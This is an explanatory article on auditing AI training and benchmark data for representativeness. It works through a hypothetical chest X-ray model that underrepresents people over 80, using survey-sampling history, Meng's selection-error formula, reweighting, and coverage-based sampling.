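# Auditing Training Data and Benchmarks for Representation of the Whole Population

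## What a training-data audit examines

A training-data audit examines where the data behind an AI system came from, who collected it and how, which people it describes and which it leaves out. It also covers the test data, because the accuracy figures that developers publish depend on it as heavily as on the training data. It is one form of AI auditing, which *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines as the systematic assessment of a system, its development or its use against specified technical, organisational, legal or ethical criteria.

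Machine-learning models learn their rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. To build a model that reads chest X-rays, developers gather scans and label each one with the answer the model should learn to predict, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". They then split the labeled scans into three parts. On the largest part, the training data, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the labels. A smaller part, the validation data, helps the developers choose between versions of the model. They set aside the rest, the test data, until the end, when they compare the model's predictions with the labels and report the score. Many developers also run the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, to compare it with other systems.

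Testing a model on held-out data can reveal that it has merely memorised its training examples, but not that the dataset underrepresents some groups. If few of the medical scans in a dataset come from old people, few of the test scans will either, and the model can fail old patients with hardly any effect on its score. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, distinguish the development population, the people in the training and test data, from the use population, the people whose data the model processes after deployment, which may differ from the first.

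### A chest X-ray model for one region

In a hypothetical case, a health authority wants a triage model to sort chest X-rays so that radiologists see the urgent ones first. The model will serve a region of 1,000,000 adults, 10% of whom are over 80. The developers train it on 20,000 scans from two city hospitals and test it on another 2,000, but only 4% of the scans in each set come from people over 80.

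| | Total | Over 80 | Share over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the region | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Training scans | 20,000 | 800 | 4% |
| Test scans | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |

The 4% is plausible. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of images from people aged 80 and over in four large public collections, counting only the standard standing view. The share was 0.9% in ChestX-ray14 (US National Institutes of Health), 9.8% in CheXpert (Stanford), 10.6% in the training portion of MIMIC-CXR (a Boston hospital) and 20.8% in PadChest (Alicante, Spain).

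The example simplifies by counting people rather than scans. Old people probably have more chest X-rays than young people, so the over-80s' share of the scans that reach the model would likely be above 10%.

### From population to score

Total Survey Error is survey statisticians' standard account of how a figure about a population can go wrong. If the data is a table with one row per person, errors of representation mean that the rows hold the wrong mix of people, and errors of measurement mean that the cells hold wrong values. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) applies this division to machine learning. Puts and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, propose a full version for models, called Total Machine Learning Error.

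The division matters in practice because different problems need different fixes, and an auditor who reports only that "the data is biased" has not told an engineer which fix to use. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds photographs of women, and the detector improves. A co-worker has a model that rates job candidates, and it rates women lower. He also adds more women, but the model doesn't improve, because its labels are ratings that people gave the candidates, and those ratings are the source of the bias.

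A training-data audit starts with the target population, all the people the system is meant to serve. Developers can go wrong before they collect any data by leaving this population vague. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Portuguese hate-speech detector intended for worldwide release. Posts gathered at random would come overwhelmingly from Brazil, but the detector also has to work in Angola, Mozambique and Portugal, where "bicha", a slur in Brazil, means a queue. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist that asks developers to define the target population and report how far the dataset departs from it. Measuring that departure requires a reference distribution, meaning trusted figures on the target population, such as a census. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026)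 goes further and holds that bias has meaning only relative to a stated goal or reference.

Collectors cannot draw data directly from a population, so they use a sampling frame, the list or source available to them. In the X-ray case, the frame is the patients of two city hospitals. Coverage error occurs when the people in the frame differ from the population. People in the region who never attend those hospitals are missing however many scans the developers gather (undercoverage), while patients who travel in from elsewhere are included even though they are not part of the population (overcoverage). Suresh and Guttag give the example of data from smartphone apps, which under-represent older and poorer people because fewer of them own smartphones.

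Collecting more data does not fix a bad sampling frame, and even with a good frame, the number of records can overstate how much information the data contains. ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 images, but they come from 30,805 patients, and repeat scans of one person provide less information than scans of different people. Statisticians account for this with the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would give an estimate with the same precision or error. For most questions about a region's patients, the effective size of the 20,000 hospital scans will be well below 20,000.

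People in the sampling frame can still be missing from the records. In surveys, this causes nonresponse error when the people who take part differ from those who do not. Hospital imaging data have a similar gap because they include only patients for whom someone ordered a scan. If a doctor treats an 85-year-old care home resident's cough without an X-ray, that patient does not appear in the data. Suresh and Guttag note that data on a condition may exist only for patients whom doctors thought ill enough to bring in. Selection bias is the general name for a systematic difference between those who enter a dataset and those who do not.

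Filtering can make a dataset less representative. Moroianu and colleagues kept 75,639 of the 377,095 images in MIMIC-CXR, about a fifth. They dropped images not taken from their chosen angle, images whose reports lacked a usable summary, patients with no recorded age or sex, and patients outside four categories of race and ethnicity. Each rule has a sensible technical reason. But the first rule excluded front-to-back images, which hospitals commonly take at the bedside of patients who cannot stand, so it will have removed many of the frailest patients, and the last rule removed whole racial and ethnic groups by design.

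Labels introduce measurement error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label as a noisy reading of a hidden truth, with separate contributions from the item, the person labelling it and chance. Often, software does the labelling instead. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) reproduce a radiologist's report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia"; the software that turned reports into labels marked the scan as pneumonia. The software would presumably make the same mistake every time, so a label can be reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement under the same conditions gives the same result, and still be wrong.

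With enough data, random mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes that fall more heavily on one group do not. Suresh and Guttag give the example of using "arrested" to stand for "committed a crime". Where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, the same conduct produces more arrests, and extra data only repeats the pattern. For prediction, *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions* recommends that errors in the training data arise in much the same way as errors in the data the model will later receive, so error-free training data is not always the aim. For example, a model that will read blurred bedside scans should probably see some in training.

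Then comes the model itself. Training minimises the average loss, a number for how wrong the predictions are, and in the X-ray example that average is

average loss = 0.96 × (loss on people aged 80 or under) + 0.04 × (loss on people over 80).

A one-unit gain for the younger group therefore offsets a loss of up to 24 units for the older one. With the region's true shares, the figure would be 9, which is still high. This supports Suresh and Guttag's warning that a group making up 5% of the population may get a less reliable model even from a perfect sample. A flexible enough model could avoid this trade-off, but it would still have only 800 scans from which to learn what disease looks like in the very old.

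A model can also go wrong by applying one rule to groups whose bodies differ, which Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias. They cite HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, whose levels differ in complicated ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes. A model may also rely on non-medical features of a scan. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to tell, from the pixels alone, which of the four public collections a scan came from. It was almost always right, whereas guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Text stamped on the image or a scanner's processing can reveal the source, and a diagnostic model can use the same cues.

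The last step is scoring the model, where an evaluation error arises if the test leaves out, or barely includes, people who matter. Suppose the triage model is right for 95% of people aged 80 or under and 70% of people over 80, and scores 94.0% on the test set. If it were right for only 50% of people over 80, its score would still be 93.2%. This is why Bergman and colleagues regard poor representation in test data as hard to detect and perhaps a greater problem than poor representation in training data. In the best-known case, researchers found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis products did drastically worse on darker-skinned women. Such women appeared in just 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common benchmarks, so the failure had little effect on the products' scores.

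Even a test designed to balance groups can have too few people in some of them. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) used equal numbers of ChestX-ray14 images for each combination of sex, age band and finding. The researchers had to drop pneumonia because the collection held only five positive cases from men over 80. They also merged everyone over 60 into one band, so the balanced test has no separate result for the very old.

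A high score can mislead because a model may do much worse on scans from a different source. Rafferty and Rajan measured how well models rank ill patients above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One network trained on ChestX-ray14 scored 0.921 on held-back scans from the same source, 0.723 on PadChest and 0.516 on CheXpert. Some of the drop may come from the labels, which different software produced for each collection, but label differences alone are unlikely to explain a fall to near guessing.

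Rafferty and Rajan also split the results by age, using F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and for which 1 is perfect. In ChestX-ray14, the network scored 0.839 for patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.470 for the over-65s, who made up 11.9% of the images. They conclude that performance closely follows each group's share of the data. That seems too strong, because in PadChest the over-65s made up 62.6% of the images, yet F1 was still slightly lower for them (0.702) than for patients aged 40 to 64 (0.720).

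A test can include the right people and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. The triage model's score measures agreement with labels on stored scans, but the health authority wants urgent patients to reach a radiologist sooner, and the model could score well without achieving that. Some objections can't be resolved by changing the data. In 2018 women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and Suresh and Guttag observe that whether an image search for "CEO" should show that proportion is a judgement about harm, which better sampling can't settle.

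### Who carries out audits, and what they can see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes auditors by who engages them. Internal auditors work for the developer and can, in principle, see everything. External auditors are independent, but the developer hires them and a contract typically sets the scope of the audit. Third-party auditors are not paid by the developer. They include regulators, who may have legal powers to demand information, and academic researchers, journalists and non-profits, who often have no such powers and sometimes work without telling the developer.

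What an audit can examine depends on the auditor's access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and observes the outputs. Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's workings, and white-box access reveals them fully, including the weights, which are the internal numbers set during training. None of these includes the training data. To examine that, an auditor needs what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls outside-the-box access, which can cover data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Companies guard this information closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts proprietary training data among a developer's sensitive assets and recommends agreements that specify what auditors may examine and how they may use and store it.

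Auditors need access to the model as well as its training data. Cen and Alur point out that the same data can yield many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the design and settings the developers choose. They conclude that auditors need black-box access at a minimum. An auditor with only the 20,000 scans could suspect that the model fails the over-80s but would have to test it to confirm this, and testing alone might not show why it fails.

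More test cases may help an auditor measure a gap between groups more than access to the model's internals does. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and had simulated auditors estimate the difference between each one's average predictions for two groups. The number of queries and the auditor's computing power affected the estimates more than access to the internals did. Classifiers with five inputs are much simpler than an X-ray model, but the result is plausible because the gap is a difference between two averages, which can be estimated more precisely with more cases. An auditor of the triage model should probably ask for more scans of people over 80 before asking for the model's weights.

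Auditors also need to know which group each person belongs to, but this is often not recorded. They can guess it from a proxy attribute, a recorded feature such as a surname or postcode, though the law does not always allow this. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. As Cen and Alur describe, the rules forbid inferred data, so auditors must leave applicants whose race or sex was not recorded out of that part of the analysis.

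Auditors disagree about what to check first. Some look for proportional representation, in which each group has the same share of the dataset as of the target population. If over-80s make up 10% of that population, these auditors would want them to supply 10% of the scans. Others look for coverage, which requires at least a stated number of examples from every relevant group, whatever its share of the population. Others care more about outcomes than the make-up of the data, and call for disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a system's performance separately for each group. Some start with provenance, the record of where the data came from, who collected it, under what terms and what they did to it. They want developers to set this out in a datasheet, a structured document covering a dataset's purpose, composition, collection and limits.

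## The view that data should mirror the population

Survey statisticians hold that a dataset supports conclusions about a population only if its users know how people came to be included or can correct for it, and that collecting more records in the same way does not help. Their ideal is proportional representation, in which the dataset mirrors the target population. The raw records need not match the population if an analyst can weight them so that they do. The argument comes from opinion polling, where election results eventually show which pollsters were right.

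### The Literary Digest poll

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, mailed about 10 million cards asking people how they would vote for president. Nearly 2.4 million people replied, with 54% choosing the Republican, Alf Landon, and 41% choosing President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote, and the magazine went out of business two years later.

*"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) shows that nonresponse caused more of the poll's error than the sampling frame, which textbooks usually blame. The magazine took most of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, and in the Depression the owners of telephones and cars were richer than other voters. Lusinchi used a Gallup poll from May 1937 that asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* card and whether they had sent it back.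 Counting only votes for the two main candidates, Roosevelt won 62.5% in the election, an estimated 56.6% among everyone on the mailing list and 42.9% on the returned cards. The list therefore accounts for 5.9 points of the error and nonresponse for 13.7. About a third of Landon's supporters on the list returned their cards, compared with a fifth of Roosevelt's.

The split is approximate because it rests on 764 people, 64% of whom said they had returned the card when the true rate was 24%, and Lusinchi had to estimate the correction for those who had not. But a separate survey in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, also found that Landon's supporters were much more likely to reply. An auditor who compared only the mailing list with the electorate would have missed most of the problem.

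The magazine could have partly corrected its poll, because its cards also asked how people had voted in 1932. Chance, Kerr and Palmer calculate this correction in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*. Of those who reported a vote in 1932, 50.7% said they had voted Republican, but the true figure was 39.65%. Each of these people should count as 39.65/50.7 = 0.782 of a person, and each former Democratic voter as 1.197. With such weights in every state, Roosevelt wins 276 electoral votes, a bare majority. Landon won only 8 in the real election, so the correction gives the right winner but gets the margin badly wrong. Presumably the 1932 Roosevelt voters who returned a card differed from those who didn't, which weighting by the 1932 vote can't correct.

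### Random selection and the word "representative"

Statisticians began arguing about how to choose a sample in 1895, when Anders Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen part of a population could stand for the whole. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the dispute. Supporters of purposive selection chose a sample that matched the population on known facts and assumed it would also match on unknown ones. To learn the average length of people's right arms, for example, one could pick people whose left arms are of average length. This works because the two lengths are closely correlated, but researchers rarely have a correlation that strong. Supporters of random selection left the choice to chance so that no trait, recorded or not, could systematically affect who was chosen.

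The Institute endorsed both methods in 1926. A 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman helped establish random selection as the better one. The theory that grew from it allows people to have different chances of selection, as long as researchers know what those chances are. In stratified sampling, for example, researchers divide the population into groups and draw at random within each, and they may draw more heavily from some groups than others. Weighting each record by one divided by that person's chance of selection then restores the population's proportions on average. Neyman therefore applied the word "representative" to the method, not the sample. A single random sample can differ from the population by chance, but the method lets researchers calculate how large the difference is likely to be.

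Most people use the word more loosely. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller sorted its uses into six categories in four papers from 1979 and 1980. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applies these categories to AI. The table illustrates each with the chest X-ray model.

| Meaning of "representative" | In the X-ray example |
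|---|---|
| Praise without evidence | The developers call their scans representative and give no reason |
| Absence of selective forces | Nothing about a patient affected whether the scan entered the dataset |
| Miniature of the population | 10% of the scans come from people over 80, as in the region |
| Typical or ideal case | The developers use one hospital because it seems average |
| Coverage | Some scans come from every relevant group |
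| Name for a sampling method | The developers go on to describe exactly how they drew the scans |

On this view, a dataset should be a miniature of the population, collected without selective forces that favor some members over others. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, who also compared miniature samples with samples chosen for coverage in an experiment on US census data, found recent machine-learning work that uses "representative" simply as praise for the data. For instance, the documentation of one 2021 question-answering dataset describes a sample of Wikipedia passages as representative of all possible time-sensitive information.

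Chasalow and Levy point to other confusions about the word "representative". Developers often call a test set representative when it only resembles the dataset they split it from. Some researchers use "user-representative" for a sample with equal numbers from each group, which doesn't mirror the population if the groups differ in size. In politics the word also lends authority. George Gallup advertised his polls as the voice of the common man, but Lusinchi notes that he deliberately undersampled women, black people and the poor because he wanted his samples to mirror the people who voted. A sample that mirrors one population can therefore misrepresent another. When a law requires "sufficiently representative" data, as Article 10 of the EU's AI Act does, someone still has to decide which population the data should represent and in what respects.

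### Why size does not repair selection

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error that selection causes. Take a population of N people, each with some value Y, such as 1 for a person over 80 and 0 for anyone else. Let R be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for the rest, and let f be the fraction of the population in the dataset. The dataset's average is the population average of R × Y divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtracting the true average gives

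error = [average of (R × Y) − f × average of Y] / f.

The part in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of Y is σ. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Putting these in and dividing by f leaves

error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ.

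The three factors measure how selective the recording was, how much of the population is missing and how much people vary. The formula is pure algebra, so it holds for any dataset, whatever the collection method, as long as the recorded values are accurate.

In the X-ray example, if each of the 20,000 scans comes from a different person, f is 0.02 and √(0.98/0.02) is 7. The standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, and the over-80s' share is 0.06 too low. So ρ is −0.06/(7 × 0.3), or about −0.029. A correlation that many researchers would dismiss as too small corresponds here to a loss of more than half of the group's proper share.

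The formula also yields an effective sample size. A simple random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting this equal to the error above gives

m = f / ((1−f) × ρ²).

For the X-ray data, m is 25, so the 20,000 scans would give about as good an estimate of the share of the region's population over 80 as asking 25 people chosen at random.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose pollsters had gathered answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation in a tied race, 95 of every 10,000 Trump supporters would answer, compared with 105 of every 10,000 other voters. The error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, and m is about 400. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of less than 0.1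 points for 2.3 million answers, but 5 points for a sample of 400. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way more data makes people surer of a wrong estimate.

Random selection avoids the problem by keeping ρ at around 1/√N, which is tiny in a large population. Other ways of gathering data don't ensure that ρ is this small. If ρ and f are fixed, the ratio of the error to that of a random sample of the same size grows with √N, so it is larger for a country than for a town.

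Size does help when a dataset includes nearly everyone. Meng compares a register covering 80% of a population with a 1% random survey that 60% of people answer. The register gives the more accurate average unless its ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's, or about 13 times if the register covers only 50%. But an analyst cannot calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because everyone in it was included (R = 1). Calculating ρ requires an outside source for the true value, which is why an audit of this kind needs a reference distribution.

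### Three surveys of vaccination

During the US vaccination campaign of 2021, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given, while several surveys asked people whether they had received one. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three of these surveys with the official count in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*.

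| Survey | Responses | Recruitment | Main weighting variables | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations in Facebook feeds | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to households on the census address list | Age, sex, state, race, education | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a week | Online panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | Age, gender, race, education, income, region | 4.2 points |

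In April the Facebook survey estimated the vaccination rate about as well as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have. The official count was flawed too, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error in May was at least 14 points. Small surveys were not always accurate either. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure.

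Better weighting would not have solved the problem. The Facebook survey under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points and did not weight on education. Household Pulse weighted on both education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of Axios–Ipsos using only age and gender, to approximate Facebook's weighting. The result overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at that time, so most of the difference came from recruitment. Axios–Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none. The researchers suspect that the larger surveys reached too few Republicans and rural people, but neither survey collected data on party affiliation.

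Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, objected in *Big data, big problems*. They agree that it overestimated vaccination, but say they built it to spot sudden changes and compare places, and that a steady bias does little harm to either use. By early May, the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate closely matched the official one, with a rank correlation of 0.8 (1 would mean the same order). In their simulations, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer, to rank the states as accurately.

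However, the bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Still, Reinhart and Tibshirani are right that no single number can measure a dataset's quality for every purpose, and Meng also defines data quality relative to a particular study. The survey's responses were nearly worthless for estimating the national rate but quite good for ranking the states. An auditor therefore has to specify how the data will be used before judging its quality.

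### The audit procedure

The auditor first chooses a reference distribution. For the triage model, the best reference would be a count of everyone who has a chest X-ray in the region, but this example uses the census figure of 10% of people aged over 80.

The auditor then compares the dataset with the reference, using a distance measure chosen in advance. A simple one is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares. For the X-ray data this is ½ × (|0.04 − 0.10| + |0.96 − 0.90|) = 0.06, so 6% of the scans would have to change age group for the shares to match. In a random sample of 20,000, chance alone would rarely move the over-80s' share by more than half a percentage point.

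Total variation distance changes little when a small group is missing from the dataset. If the group makes up 0.5% of the population, the distance may be only 0.005. Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies each group's population share by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the group's share of the dataset, then adds up the results. It becomes infinite if any group is missing, so the two measures are worth reporting together, along with the shares.

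A dataset can match the population on each trait separately but not on combinations of traits. Suppose that half the region's adults are women, and that women over 80 are 6% of adults and men over 80 are 4%. A dataset that was half women and 10% over-80s could still contain 1% women over 80 and 9% men over 80. Its distance from the region would be zero on sex alone or age alone, but 0.10 on the two together.

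Comparing several attributes jointly soon leaves too little data for each combination. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and ten districts make 600 combinations, so 20,000 scans average 33 per combination, and many combinations probably have none. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite researchers who tried to balance ImageNet, a large image collection, and could do so for only one attribute at a time. The reference figures also often give only a separate distribution for each attribute. Analysts can then use raking, which adjusts the weights to match one distribution, then the next, and repeats until all of them fit. Lusinchi used it to estimate how telephone and car owners had voted.

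The last step is reweighting. Each record's weight is its group's share of the population divided by its share of the dataset. The over-80s get 0.10/0.04 = 2.5 and everyone else gets 0.90/0.96 = 0.9375. In training, developers multiply each scan's loss by its weight, which raises the over-80s' total weight in the average loss from 4% to 10%. In testing, they average the results with the same weights. A model that is right for 95% of younger people and 70% of over-80s then scores 92.5% instead of the unweighted 94.0%.

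Unequal weights cost some precision. The standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares:

20,000² / (800 × 2.5² + 19,200 × 0.9375²) = 400,000,000 / 21,875 ≈ 18,300.

So the weighted scans are about as precise as 18,300 equally weighted ones, a modest loss. This figure reflects only the precision lost to weighting, whereas the effective size of 25 calculated earlier also includes the effect of bias.

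### Where weighting fails

The weights are right only if the over-80s in the dataset resemble the over-80s outside it. Suppose most of the 800 scans come from people fit enough to travel to a city hospital. Each of those people counts two and a half times, while care home residents whose scans are not in the dataset do not count at all. If the model does worse on frail patients, the weighted score will be too high, even though the age table matches the population. The 1936 poll and Household Pulse failed in much the same way after weighting.

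The statisticians recommend dealing with selection when collecting the data. Bradley and colleagues conclude that careful recruitment matters at least as much as weighting. This advice is practical for the triage model, because the population of interest is people who have X-rays and the region's hospitals presumably keep the scans. The health authority could sample at random from all the archives instead of taking whatever two hospitals offer, and the sample wouldn't depend on people responding. A company that trains a model on web pages has no comparable list to draw from. At most, it could do what Meng suggests for election polls and estimate how large the error might be, using values of ρ from similar cases where the truth later became known.

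Weighting also adds no information about people over 80. The effective size of 18,300 applies to averages over the whole region. The over-80s still have 800 training scans and 80 test scans, all with the same weight. If the model gets 70% of those test scans right, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, with or without weights. Weights may also have little effect on training if the network is flexible enough to fit every scan exactly, because its loss is then zero whatever the weights are.

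A more basic objection is that a model may not need training data that mirrors the population. Meng's formula concerns averages over a population. A test score is such an average, so the formula applies to it directly, but a model in training learns how pixels relate to disease. If pneumonia looked the same at every age, a dataset with few old people could still teach the model to recognize it well. Meng leaves prediction for individuals to a later paper and calls it the harder problem. The case for mirroring is therefore stronger for test data than for training data.

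Data that perfectly mirrors a population can still serve an unjust purpose. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s charged black customers the standard price for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing census figures on mortality. Campaigners replied that death rates so soon after slavery need not last, and that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed. A statistician can accept both points, since accurate data about a population does not settle how to treat its members.

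Stratified sampling addresses the shortage of old people's scans better than weighting alone. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a study predicting suicide attempts that used a US survey with extra black, Hispanic and young adult respondents, then weighted the answers back to the national mix. The health authority could likewise draw 5,000 scans from people over 80 and 15,000 from everyone else, with weights of 0.4 and 1.2. The effective sample size for the whole region would be about 17,900, slightly below the earlier 18,300, but the developers would have more than six times as many scans of people over 80. This is possible because 100,000 people over 80 live in the region. A group with only a few hundred members could not supply 5,000 scans from different people.

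## The view that every group needs enough data

Under proportional sampling, a group that makes up 1% of the region's adults supplies 200 of the 20,000 training scans. Advocates of coverage object that how well a model learns about a group depends on the number of its members in the data, and that 200 may be too few regardless of the group's share of the population. They would over-sample small groups until each reaches a set minimum.

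*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) gives the example of a Nikon camera feature that checked whether people in a photograph had their eyes open. It classified many East Asians' open eyes as closed because its training data had too few East Asians. Training data that exactly matched the makeup of most European populations would also have had too few.

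The researchers suggest about 30 examples per group as a rule of thumb, and cite survey advice of 20 to 50 for a minor subgroup. Those figures come from the statistics of estimating averages, and an image model probably needs far more. The researchers also tested a simple classifier on the COMPAS dataset, records of 6,889 criminal defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica. The classifier used sex, age, race and marital status to predict a label derived from each person's count of prior offences. Only 100 of the defendants were Hispanic women. The researchers set aside 20 of them for testing and added the other 80 to the training data in steps of 20. With no Hispanic women in the training data, the classifier was right for fewer than half of the 20 test cases. Its accuracy for Hispanic women rose as more were added, with the gains slowing at around 40, while accuracy over all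 defendants stayed at 76%. A single test case changes the accuracy for Hispanic women by five percentage points, so the threshold of 40 is only a rough guide.

### Coverage and mirroring compared on census data

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared the two kinds of sample on 195,665 working Californians from a 2018 US Census Bureau survey. They used linear regression to predict the logarithm of income from nine features, including age, education, hours worked, sex and race. In each of five rounds, they held back a different fifth of the people for testing and drew training samples of 31,306 from the rest.

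To mirror the population, the researchers divided people into 54 strata by sex, race and age band and drew from each in proportion to its size. They drew coverage samples in two ways. Density sampling gives people a higher chance of selection the more they differ from their nearest neighbours in the data. A determinantal point process (DPP) favours sets of people who differ from one another. They also repeated the exercise with a yes/no version of the task, whether someone earns over $50,000.

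| Result in California | Mirroring sample | Density sample | DPP sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error for income | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.799 |
| White–Native American disparity in predicted income (0 = none) | 0.240 | 0.164 | 0.214 |
| Accuracy on the yes/no task | 76.7% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| White–Native American gap in the share of high earners identified | 31.6 points | 25.0 points | 29.4 points |

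The mirroring sample gave the lowest error for Californians as a whole, about 5% below the density sample's, but the density sample gave the smallest disparities. Native Americans are 0.9% of the California data, so the mirroring sample included only about 280 of them.

The order changed when Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the same models to the other states and Puerto Rico. Of the 51 areas, counting California, the density sample did better than the mirroring sample in 41, with an average improvement of 4%. Models trained on Massachusetts data showed a similar pattern. A health authority that expects other regions to use its triage model therefore has a reason to want coverage even if it cares only about average error.

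The disparity figures are weaker evidence because they are differences between two groups. They can shrink because the model got worse for White people, and the published tables don't give the error for Native Americans alone. Density sampling also picks unusual records rather than targeting any group, so it helps a minority only if its members' records are unusual. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite work on image collections in which sampling for variety failed to balance men and women.

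### How many examples each group should get

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model how a group's error depends on the make-up of the training data:

error for a group ≈ a / k^p + b / n^q + c.

Here k is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. The constant a sets how much error the group's own data can remove, and the exponent p sets how quickly it does so. The constants b and q do the same for the whole dataset, since a scan of a 50-year-old's lungs also carries information about an 85-year-old's. The last term, c, is the error that remains however much data the developers collect. Each group has its own a, b and c.

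Suppose the dataset has a fixed size, p and q are the same for every group, and the developers want the lowest average error over the population. Only the first term then depends on the mix. A group with a share g of the population and a share s of the dataset contributes g × a / (s × n)^p to the average. One more example from that group lowers its contribution by an amount proportional to g × a / s^(p+1). At the best mix this amount must be equal for all groups, because otherwise the developers could lower the average by swapping an example from one group for an example from another. So the best share for each group is proportional to

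(g × a)^(1/(p+1)).

For the X-ray model, if p = 1 and a is the same for both age groups, the groups' shares of the scans are in the ratio √0.1 to √0.9, or 1 to 3. The over-80s should then supply 25% of the scans, or 5,000 of the 20,000, although they are 10% of the region's adults. The table gives the first term of the error, in units of a/20,000.

| Over-80s' share of scans | Over 80 | 80 or under | Average for the region |
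|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (as collected) | 25 | 1.04 | 3.44 |
| 10% (proportional) | 10 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| 25% (best average) | 4 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 50% (equal) | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

So even a developer who cares only about average error should over-sample people over 80. The 801st scan of someone over 80 reduces error much more than the 19,201st scan of a younger person, by enough to outweigh the older group's small size.

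The figure of 25% depends heavily on the constants. If a is four times larger for the over-80s, their best share is 40%. If p is 0.5, it is 19%. Rolf and colleagues fitted the model to five datasets and found exponents near 0.5 for everyday photographs but only 0.13 to 0.20 for photographs of skin lesions. With p = 0.2 the best share is 14%, and going from 4% to 14% would cut the first term for the over-80s by only about a fifth, so over-sampling helps little when p is that small.

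Developers could estimate the constants from a pilot sample, but the results are unstable. Rolf and colleagues tried this with 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and repeated the exercise ten times. On average, the recommended mix reduced the error for the worse-served genre. But for a dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%. Rolf and colleagues advise treating such an estimate as one signal among many.

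### Searching for groups that are missing or too thin

An auditor who knows which groups matter can count the examples from each. It is harder to find gaps nobody thought to look for, which often lie in combinations of attributes. Suppose the 20,000 training scans have three recorded attributes, each with two values: the patient's sex, the patient's age band, and whether the patient stood for the scan or had it at the bedside.

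| | 80 or under, standing | 80 or under, bedside | Over 80, standing | Over 80, bedside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 8,900 | 600 | 460 | 12 |
| Men | 9,000 | 700 | 319 | 9 |

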